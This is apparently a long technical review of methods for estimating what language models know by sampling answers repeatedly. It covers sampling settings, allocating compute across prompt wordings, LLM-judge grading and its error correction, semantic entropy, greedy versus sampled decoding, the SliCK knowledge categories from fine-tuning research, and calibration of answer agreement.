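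Many systems also cut off improbable tokens before sampling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the two common rules. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, often 0.9 or 0.95. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Systems usually apply temperature first, then top-k, then top-p.

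Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.76 and 0.24. The third answer will never appear, however many samples are drawn. If one answer had a probability of 0.92, top-p would keep only that one, and every sample would be the same.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50, and found that such details made little difference. That is reassuring for their purpose of ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong, but sampled shares match the model's probabilities only at T = 1 without truncation, as Aboulalaâ points out. Deployed chat systems use top-p by default, so an experimenter has to check that it is off.

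Untruncated sampling occasionally produces a nonsensical answer. If improbable tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a three-token answer will contain at least one about 9% of the time. A 500-token answer will almost certainly contain one, so untruncated sampling suits short answers much better than long ones.

### Separating wording from chance

Published advice seems to conflict on whether to use limited compute for more samples, more wordings of the prompt or more questions, mainly because researchers want to estimate different things.

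Repeated sampling is mostly wasted when the goal is to estimate a benchmark's average score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of that average on MMLU, and wording for only 2.7%. Asking every question three times with the same prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as Messing's allocation, which used the same number of calls to cover more questions first and then more wordings.

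Repeated sampling helps a lot when comparing two models on the same questions, as Wang (2025) does in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so question difficulty largely cancels out and the randomness of the answers is usually the larger source of error. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 percentage points when the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. It falls to 8 when the models are compared question by question, and to between 2 and 4 when each model's scores are also averaged over repeated answers.

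Someone who wants the correct rate for each question is in a third position. Suppose the true rate varies between wordings with variance σ², and the experimenter draws R samples from each of V wordings, so that K = V × R. The variance of the average rate is

σ²/V + w/(V × R)

where w is the average of p(1 − p) over the wordings. With K fixed, the second term doesn't change, and the first shrinks as V grows. Take 30 samples, an average rate of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 between wordings, which makes w equal to 0.20. One wording sampled 30 times has a standard error of 0.22 as an estimate of the average over wordings. Six wordings with five samples each bring it down to 0.12, and thirty wordings with one sample each to 0.09.

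One sample per wording gives the best average but can't show whether the answers differ because of the wording or by chance. With at least two samples per wording, the experimenter can compare the spread between wordings with the spread that chance would produce. For example, suppose six wordings give 5, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0 correct answers out of five. The overall rate is 0.6, and chance alone would give the six rates a variance of about 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.048. The observed variance is 0.176, so the wording probably matters for this question. Six wordings with five samples each is a reasonable compromise.

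If the experimenter cares about only one prompt, for instance because a product uses it, all 30 samples should use that prompt. Its few-shot examples, the sample questions and answers placed before the real question, should also stay the same. An experimenter who changes them at every draw, as the Naver Cloud researchers did, measures an average over prompts and can't tell whether the answers disagree because of random sampling or because the examples changed.

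A new wording can make some questions easier and others harder without changing the average, so Messing's 2.7% doesn't mean that individual questions are stable. The share also depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the quality of ideas and repeated sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% and 34%. None of these figures comes from per-question rates on trivia, so Messing's recommendation to run a small pilot to find out where the variation lies seems wise.

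Pooling answers across questions can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions 30 times, always getting half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The standard error of its average accuracy, as an estimate for questions of this kind, is 0.016. Treating all 30,000 answers as independent would wrongly give 0.003. In a study of language models playing strategic games, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports that intervals that allowed for shared prompts and games were typically about four times as wide as ordinary ones.

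### Grading each answer

The simplest grader checks whether the answer exactly matches a gold answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It rarely accepts a wrong answer to a trivia question, but it rejects correct answers worded differently from every gold answer. A looser rule accepts answers that share enough words with the gold answer. Kuhn and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 on ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Such a rule can accept serious errors. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the cancer drug sotorasib, which targets KRAS G12C. The wrong answer "KRAS G12D" would pass because it shares half its words with the right one.

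Most recent work grades answers with a second language model as a judge, which receives the question, the gold answer and the proposed answer. On short factual answers, these judges agree well with people. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98% agreement on questions with a single answer. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares a GPT-5 judge with fixed rules on exam questions whose answers are whole numbers. The rules failed to extract a final answer from about a quarter of the responses, but the two methods agreed on 99.3% of the rest.

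Judges agree with people less often when a correct answer can be more or less complete. For legal questions, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, for example when the answer was accurate but underspecified, and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%. Safety is even harder to rate. Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in an average safety score, so a panel of judges makes more sense for safety ratings than for trivia.

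An experimenter can correct an average rate for known judge errors. If the judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and rejects a share b of the wrong ones, the corrected rate is

(judged rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

The legal figures give a = 0.85 and b = 0.97, so a judged rate of 0.50 is corrected to 0.57. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives an interval for the corrected rate that allows for the uncertainty in a and b, which are estimated from a limited number of human labels.

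The correction works for an average over many questions, but it can't fix the rate for a single question. If the gold answer is "United States" and the judge rejects "America", it will probably do so every time that answer appears. The model could then be right 30 times out of 30 and score zero, and more samples wouldn't help. It is therefore better, and cheaper, to grade each distinct answer once, check the most common rejected answers by hand, and apply each verdict to every copy.

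Gekhman and colleagues ran their judge only on answers that failed exact match. Correct answers were so rare among these that a random sample of 1,000 would probably have contained only about 16. They therefore had people check 1,080 answers, some that the judge had accepted and some that it had rejected.

Graders also need to decide in advance how close a numeric answer must be to count as correct, and how to score a response that doesn't commit to one answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised set of short factual questions, gives an accepted range for each numeric answer instead of a general rule about significant figures. It treats a list of guesses as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by naming several candidates. Graders should also count refusals separately. A model that is right 12 times, wrong 3 times and declines 15 times is right in 40% of all samples but 80% of its attempts.

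### Grouping answers by meaning

Measuring agreement requires a rule for when two samples count as the same answer. Comparing strings would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Kuhn and colleagues instead grouped two answers together if each implied the other, given the question (two-way entailment). They made the comparisons with a small language model trained to recognise entailment, which matched the researchers' own labels on 92.7% of the TriviaQA answers they checked.

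They then computed the entropy of the groups, which they called semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. In their example, the answers to a question about the capital of France are "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives groups of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. When token probabilities are unavailable, the experimenter can use each group's share of the samples instead.

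Unlike agreement, entropy depends on how the samples outside the most common answer are distributed. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, agreement is 0.6 and entropy is 0.67. If the other 40% is spread evenly over four answers, agreement is still 0.6 but entropy is 1.23. The first pattern suggests confusion between two candidates, and the second looks more like guessing.

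With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 for predicting whether a 30-billion-parameter model would answer TriviaQA questions correctly. Counting the groups of answers with the same meaning gave 0.79, so most of the benefit came from the grouping. Farquhar and colleagues later reported an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). They limited the method to arbitrary errors, because a model that repeats the same mistake has low entropy.

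Ten samples are too few to measure the entropy itself. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that entropy calculated from each group's share of the samples is too low on average, because small samples miss some of the possible answers. They borrowed a correction from ecologists, who use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey has missed. If ten samples contain k groups and f of these appear once, the basic estimate of the total number of groups is 10k/(10 − f). Six answers of "the United States", three of "Poland" and one of "Scandinavia" give 30/9, or about 3.3 groups. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, estimating entropy with a refined version of this correction roughly halved the mean squared error for all five models.

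Other successors, such as Kernel Language Entropy and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, replace the sharp division into groups with degrees of similarity. McCabe and colleagues note that these methods are harder to interpret and have more settings to choose. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another small-sample entropy estimator. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, still includes the original method among its detectors. For short factual answers, the share of samples in each group is often enough, and it is easier to explain than any of the entropies.

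### Answers at different levels of detail

Grouping by two-way entailment fails when answers are compatible but differ in precision. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

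Grouping two answers when only one entails the other doesn't solve the problem, because it can put contradictory answers in the same group. "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998" both imply "1998", so all three would end up together.

Graders also differ in how they treat an answer's level of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) proposes gold answers at several levels, so that both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are correct for Barack Obama's date of birth. With this grading, a decoding method that combines several sampled answers into one at a suitable level of detail raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average. The grader in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) has a separate "partial answer" label for accurate answers at the wrong level, including those with more detail than the gold answer.

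Accepting every true but vague answer would make high scores too easy to get. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) therefore compares its trained models' answers with generic ones such as "an author" and ranks the more precise of two correct answers higher.

The simplest remedy is to ask for a particular level of detail, such as the year. Where that isn't possible, the experimenter can report a rate at each level. Suppose the correct date is 1 October 1998, and ten samples consist of six of "1 October 1998", three of "1998" and one of "1 September 1998". The correct rate is 0.6 for the day and 1.0 for the year. Reporting both rates gives more information about what the model can recall than reporting either one alone.

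### When samples and descriptions disagree

All of this assumes that a model's answer probabilities reflect what it has learned. That may not hold for instruction-tuned models, which are text predictors trained further to act as assistants. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and called it 200 times at T = 1. It answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%.

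They measured the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Over five such tasks, the average distance from the target distribution was 0.52 when the model sampled from it and 0.03 when the model described it.

To get the 0.03, the model only had to repeat a distribution stated in the prompt. A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Its descriptions were an average distance of 0.22 from the real survey results, compared with 0.46 for samples from simulated respondents.

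Instruction tuning seems to be part of the cause. In three families of smaller models, the average distance rose from 0.19 or 0.20 before tuning to between 0.34 and 0.54 after. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, the distance grew at every stage of additional training.

GPT-4o answered A every time because it gave A nearly all of the probability. The samples reflected that accurately, so these results don't show that repeated sampling mismeasures a model's probabilities. On a factual question, a model should ideally give the right answer every time rather than spread its answers. Jang and colleagues explicitly leave factual recall outside the scope of their findings.

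However, they show that a model can hold information about alternatives that never appears in its samples. If instruction tuning has a similar effect on factual answers, 30 identical samples from a tuned model are weaker evidence of knowledge than 30 from the model before tuning, and comparing the two by agreement alone would be a mistake. Asking a model to describe its uncertainty isn't an established substitute, since a model that describes public opinion well can't necessarily estimate its own chance of being right.

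### A protocol for 1,000 questions

The following design should suit most studies of short factual answers.

1. Write questions that ask for one answer at a stated level of detail. Fix the prompt and the grading rules before sampling.
2. Draw 30 answers per question in separate calls, at T = 1, with top-p set to 1 and top-k off.
3. For a random 200 questions, draw another 30 answers, six from each of five new wordings, to see how much the wording matters.
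4. Grade by exact match first. Send each distinct remaining answer to a judge from a different model family, since judges tend to favour their own output.
5. Group the distinct answers to each question by meaning and compute agreement.
6. Have a person check about 300 verdicts, half of them acceptances and half rejections, and include the most common rejected answers.
7. Report the correct rate with its Wilson interval, agreement, and the share of refusals.

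The cost depends mainly on the lengths of the prompt and the answers. The table assumes a 400-token prompt with worked examples, 10-token answers and about 5,000 distinct answers for the judge to grade.

| Step | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main samples | 30,000 | 12.0 million | 0.30 million |
| Other wordings | 6,000 | 2.4 million | 0.06 million |
| Judging | 5,000 | 1.5 million | 0.03 million |
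| Grouping | 1,000 | 0.3 million | 0.05 million |
| Total | 42,000 | 16.2 million | 0.44 million |

At illustrative prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, this comes to about $18. The human checks would take two and a half hours at 30 seconds each and probably cost more than the computing. If the model reasons for 2,000 tokens before each answer, the output tokens for the 36,000 sampled answers alone would cost about $360.

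Drawing 1,000 answers to every question would cost about $450 even without reasoning. It makes more sense to do this only for questions where none of the first 30 answers is correct, which would cost about $45 for 100 such questions. The rate of correct answers should then be estimated from the new answers alone. These questions were chosen because their first 30 answers were all wrong, so including those answers would bias the estimate downward.

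## Comparing the samples with the greedy answer

Most published evaluations of language models score one output per question, often the greedy one. Adding a greedy answer to the protocol above takes one more call per question, or 1,000 calls on top of 42,000. Comparing the greedy answer with the samples is useful mainly for split items, questions where the model gives substantial probability to two or more answers.

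### How greedy decoding hides a split

Greedy decoding reduces the probability of a correct answer to right or wrong. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, each with two possible one-token answers. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on 80 questions and 0.05 on the other 20. Model B gives it 0.55 on the same 80 and 0.45 on the other 20. Both score 80% with greedy decoding, but their average correct rates are 0.77 and 0.53.

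Anyone who can see the token probabilities can recover this difference without sampling. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) proposes measuring uncertainty by the negative log-probability of the greedy answer. This value is 0.05 for an answer with probability 0.95 and 0.60 for one with probability 0.55. In the paper's experiments, this measure worked better than methods that sample many answers and group them.

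A split can also make greedy decoding return a less probable answer, as in the earlier example with New York and Boston. This can happen even when the first token has more than half of the probability. If "New" has probability 0.55, shared equally by "New York" and "New Delhi", and "Paris" has 0.45, greedy decoding returns an answer with probability 0.275. Thirty samples at T = 1 would give Paris 13 or 14 times and each of the other cities about 8 times.

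The loss is often smaller than this. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the greedy sequence has probability 0.048 and another has 0.054. Searching for the most probable whole string isn't an obvious remedy. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) cites work on machine translation in which an exact search often returned an empty string.

When a model reasons before answering, greedy decoding has more chances to miss the model's most probable answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines an answer's probability as the sum over all the reasoning paths that lead to it, but greedy decoding follows only one. If that path has probability 0.10 and ends in 12, while eight others with probability 0.05 each end in 15, the model will return 12 even though 15 is four times as likely.

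Wording can split the probability too. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. Suppose "America" has 0.25, "USA" 0.20, "US" 0.15 and "Poland" 0.40. Greedy decoding returns "Poland", although the model gives the United States 0.60 in total. The log-probability of the greedy answer can understate the model's confidence for the same reason. In the earlier example with "Paris" and "It's Paris", the string "Paris" has a probability of at most 0.5, although the model gives that answer 0.9 in total.

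Holtzman and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions, where an experimenter compares the probabilities of the listed options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from synonyms can't change the result if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30 and all other strings total 0.15, the first option stays ahead, because adding the entire 0.15 to the second would bring it only to 0.45.

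Neither problem affects an answer with more than half of the probability, but the output alone doesn't show whether an answer has that much.

### When the samples are right and the greedy answer is wrong

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often this matters on mathematics problems. They compared one greedy answer with the most common of five samples at T = 0.7, using two small models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, as well as versions compressed to four bits per parameter. The table shows four of their eight results, each from 200 problems.

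| Model and test | Greedy score | Voting score | Only the vote was right | Only greedy was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 4-bit, MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 4-bit, MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

In the first row, the scores differ by only 1.5 points, but the two methods had different outcomes on 22.5% of the problems. The difference in total scores is therefore a poor measure of how often the samples and the greedy answer disagree.

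Five samples are too few to determine which answer a model is most likely to give, and many of these disagreements are probably noise. In 80 to 90% of the cases where the greedy answer was correct and the voted answer was wrong, the voted answer had at most two of the five votes. The correct answer was often among the samples but was not chosen. The same noise must explain some of the cases where voting was right and greedy decoding was wrong.

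Voting can gain much more with more samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an earlier result in which voting over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The correct answer can win the vote with only 30% of the probability if the wrong answers scatter widely. The benefit has shrunk as models have improved. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains now level off early and sometimes reverse at high sample counts, because newer models solve many of these problems in one attempt.

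### Sorting facts with SliCK

For factual questions, the most detailed comparison comes from research on a different problem. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked whether teaching a model new facts makes it get old ones wrong, so they had to know which facts were new to the model.

The researchers who developed SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) applied it to PaLM 2-S, a Google model not trained as an assistant, using EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from the Wikidata database. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions of the same kind. With each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at T = 0.5, which gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question and more than 15 million answers in all. They then sorted the facts into four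 categories.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts | Example question and gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist |
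| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County |

Greedy decoding never gave the right answer for 53% of the facts, but sampling produced it at least once for about a third of these. A test with one greedy answer per question would not distinguish WeaklyKnown facts from Unknown ones, and its result for a MaybeKnown fact would depend on which examples were in the prompt.

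Some of these facts count as "Known" on weak evidence, because an answer with a 1% chance per draw has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 160 draws. Journalism is a common job, so a model that knew nothing about Scott McGrew might still name it eventually. Only 5% of questions about which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of questions about where a person was born. Models may know countries better, but the right country is also much easier to guess.

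Other choices have the opposite effect and move facts into Unknown. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes unlikely answers even less likely. If a one-token answer has probability 0.1 at T = 1 and the only other answer has 0.9, its probability at T = 0.5 is about 0.012, and there is a 14% chance that it appears in none of the 160 samples. Gekhman and colleagues also graded by exact match. When they checked 100 rejected answers by hand, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the gold answer and four gave a different level of detail. Both choices make the boundary between WeaklyKnown and Unknown approximate.

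### Testing the categories

To see whether the categories meant anything, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Each copy learned from 6,142 questions, either all from one category or in the natural mix. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. These are the test accuracies, in percent, when training stopped at its best point on a separate development set:

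| Training questions | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

In every row, accuracy falls from HighlyKnown to Unknown. The HighlyKnown column is the least surprising, since it mostly shows that the model still gives the correct greedy answers it gave before training. The WeaklyKnown column is a better test of sampling, because greedy decoding had failed on all of those questions before training. After training, the model got 6.5 to 14.1% of them right, compared with at most 1.8% of the Unknown ones, so even a rare correct sample is informative. But the model still got most WeaklyKnown questions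 wrong, and some of the difference could come from answers that are easy to guess.

MaybeKnown questions were the best training material. Training on them instead of HighlyKnown questions raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. A single prompt could not have identified these questions, which is a practical reason to look beyond one greedy answer.

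Unknown questions did little harm at first, because the model learned them slowly. After 50 passes through the data it had memorised them all, and the copy trained only on Unknown questions had fallen to 25.8% overall and 55.8% on HighlyKnown facts. Across the different training mixtures, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning an unknown fact hurt slightly more than learning a known one helped.

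Relabelling the Unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented most of this damage. When the training questions were half Known and half Unknown, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36% of all the test questions, compared with 43% for a model that attempted every question, so the relabelling also reduced the number of correct answers.

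Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with P(True). They asked the original model whether each gold answer was correct and labelled low-scoring facts as unknown. When both methods labelled the same share of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered questions about many more of P(True)'s unknowns than SliCK's, so P(True) had mislabelled more facts that the model could recall. The researchers call this comparison preliminary. Kadavath and colleagues designed P(True) for a model's own answers, but this test used it on gold answers the model might never have produced.

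Using fewer than ten prompts made the Unknown category less reliable, because some correct answers appeared only with particular examples. But each prompt contributed 17 answers, so using fewer prompts also meant collecting fewer answers, and this test doesn't separate the two effects.

### What later studies add

The original experiments used one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, applied SliCK to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and again found that learning Unknown facts damages HighlyKnown ones. Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts held out of training fell by about 15 points from its peak, but by only about 2 when they penalised the model for drifting from its earlier output probabilities. The damage seems to come from overlap between new and old facts. Invented place names such as "Bergadena" interfered with facts about real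 cities, while even a million random codes did almost no harm. The main experiments left out MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts, so they provide less evidence about the middle of the scale than about its ends.

A study of medical codes tests the middle cases better. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama 3.1 8B the identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they drew 50 answers per term at T = 1. The model needed an average of 11.4 passes through the training data to learn terms with no correct samples, 2.9 for terms with at least one, and 1.0 for terms with at least 10% correct. Guessing can't explain much of this, because the full list has nearly 19,000 identifiers and 50 random picks would include the right one only about 0.3% of the time. The difference remained after the researchers allowed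 for how often the terms and identifiers appear in medical papers. For facts like these, a rare correct sample is good evidence that the model has stored something.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to long answers. They broke each training response into separate claims, wrote five questions about each claim and sampled two answers per question. They kept a claim if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. When a small Qwen model trained on the remaining claims wrote biographies, evidence supported 56.2% of its claims, up from 36.0%. But it refused 252 of 500 requests, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell by half. The model left out weakly known facts as well as unknown ones, perhaps because ten answers per claim are too few to tell them apart.

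### The case for greedy decoding

Even so, a greedy answer usually scores about as well as a single random sample, or better. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reports that greedy decoding beat the average score of several samples on most benchmarks. The exception was AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended responses. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on three reasoning benchmarks. Greedy decoding scored from 0.2 points below to 2.8 points above the average single sample at T = 0.7.

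Some arithmetic explains why. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Always choosing the first succeeds 60% of the time. A random draw succeeds with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In general, with the most probable answer at p₁, a draw succeeds with probability

Σ pᵢ² ≤ p₁ Σ pᵢ = p₁

so one sample can't do better on average than the top answer.

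Real models are not perfectly calibrated. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out how much error the argument can tolerate. Let q(a₁) be the model's probability for its top answer, q(a) its probability for a sampled answer, and E₁ and Eₛ the average errors in those two probabilities. The top answer is at least as good a choice as a sample if

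average of [q(a₁) − q(a)] ≥ E₁ + Eₛ

For the model with answers at 0.6 and 0.4, the left side is 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08, so the two errors can total at most 0.08. The paper gives a second condition, which is easier to meet when the model's top answer is well calibrated and its other answers are not.

In tests of three models on questions about images, greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than the variation between random seeds in 24 of 27 comparisons. It also scored higher on the text-only benchmark MMLU, with 73.2% against at most 72.5% for sampling. It scored clearly lower only once, with 34.8% against 35.7%, on LLaVA-v1.5, whose top answers were less well calibrated than those of the other models.

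The proof assumes that greedy decoding picks the most probable whole answer. This is true when the answer is a single letter, but not in the "New York" example. The theory also doesn't cover majority voting, which combines the samples.

Greedy decoding can do much worse than sampling when the model has the option of giving no answer. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a model that searches a code repository for the files a task requires. Over 450 tasks, greedy decoding found the right files at a rate of 0.110, compared with 0.306 for a single sample at T = 0.9. The model returned a result on 21% of tasks with greedy decoding and 72% with sampling, although the greedy results were somewhat more accurate. If continuing the search is always slightly more probable than stopping, greedy decoding will never stop, but sampling sometimes will. This would explain the difference, though the reported figures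 don't prove it.

### Questions that six samples miss

Greedy decoding can also succeed where several samples fail. Zhou and colleagues drew six samples for each of 1,000 questions in every combination of model and benchmark. Between 5% and 44% of the questions had no correct sample, depending on the combination. One such question asks how many ways ten plates can be arranged around a circular table so that the two green ones don't touch. All six samples from Qwen 2.5 3B were wrong, but its greedy answer, 588, was correct.

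Greedy decoding solved only 0 to 9% of the questions that all six samples had missed. A seventh sample might have done about as well. If a model answers a question correctly in 10% of samples, six samples will all miss it 53% of the time, and a seventh will still have a 10% chance of being correct.

The researchers then ran greedy decoding five more times, each time replacing one layer's activation at the last token of the question with a fixed substitute, such as a vector of zeros or random numbers. Together, the ordinary greedy answer and the five altered runs solved 10 to 29% of the missed questions. The researchers conclude that training pipelines that discard every question with no correct sample lose some that the model could solve.

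The highest figures, 25 to 29%, come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where six attempts will often include a lucky guess. On the mathematics problems, the range was 10 to 23%. The comparison also favours the altered runs, because it includes only questions that the samples had failed. In a fairer test, the researchers replaced one sample with one altered run, keeping the total number of runs the same. This left an average of 1.66 fewer questions unsolved per 1,000 and helped in only eight of the twelve combinations.

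Zhou and colleagues caution that altering an activation changes the model, so the extra successes don't show that the ordinary model could reach those answers by any decoding rule. They also didn't count the questions that sampling solves but the altered runs miss.

### What a greedy score can answer

A greedy score is the right measure for a product that uses greedy decoding, because it estimates how often users will get a correct answer with that prompt. It requires only one call per question and is repeatable apart from small effects of hardware and batch size. It is also a reasonable way to compare models on multiple-choice tests, where answers are one token long and have no competing phrasings.

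The greedy answer can't show how close a model came to giving a different answer, or whether a wrong answer only narrowly beat the right one. It also can't distinguish a fact the model rarely produces from one it never learned. Repeated sampling helps with that distinction but doesn't settle it, since a model may recognise an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples.

For individual questions, the most useful figure is the share of samples that match the greedy answer. Suppose the greedy answer for the capital of Toledo District is Belmopan, and 30 samples at T = 1 give Belmopan 14 times, Punta Gorda 12 times and other towns 4 times. The Wilson intervals are 0.30 to 0.64 for Belmopan and 0.25 to 0.58 for Punta Gorda. They overlap too much to show which answer the model is more likely to give, but the question is clearly a split item. Greedy scoring would count it as an error, just as it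 would if all 30 samples had been Belmopan.

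## When the samples agree: telling knowledge from a repeated error

Thirty samples of Belmopan would give perfect agreement on a wrong answer, because agreement measures only how concentrated a model's answers are.

Suppose a model answers two questions 100 times each.

| Question | Answers | Agreement | Correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the largest ocean? | Pacific 95, Atlantic 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
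| What is the largest desert? | Sahara 95, Antarctica 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Antarctica is the largest desert, because a desert is a place with very little rain or snow. The entropy of the answers is 0.20 for both questions, and any other score computed only from the group sizes will also be identical. Drawing 1,000 samples would make the 0.95 estimate more precise in each case but still wouldn't show which answer is wrong.

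An experimenter who has the correct answers to many similar questions can check how often the most common answer is right when agreement is high. Agreement is well calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where agreement is 0.7.

### How often agreeing answers are right

An early test used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models each question 100 times at T = 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accuracy roughly equaled frequency. The researchers grouped answers by matching strings, so different phrasings of the same answer would have lowered the measured frequency and made the models look less overconfident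 than they were.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, with over 650 combinations of model, prompt style and dataset. They drew 50 samples per question at T = 1 and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models, which have had no training as assistants, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

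The researchers' explanation is that ordinary training should correct mismatches between agreement and accuracy. If a model has 70% agreement on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from its most common answer whenever it is 70% confident. Training should find this easy improvement, provided the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. It often can't when it reasons step by step, and base models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions were poorly calibrated. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was usually right even when it won by a small margin.

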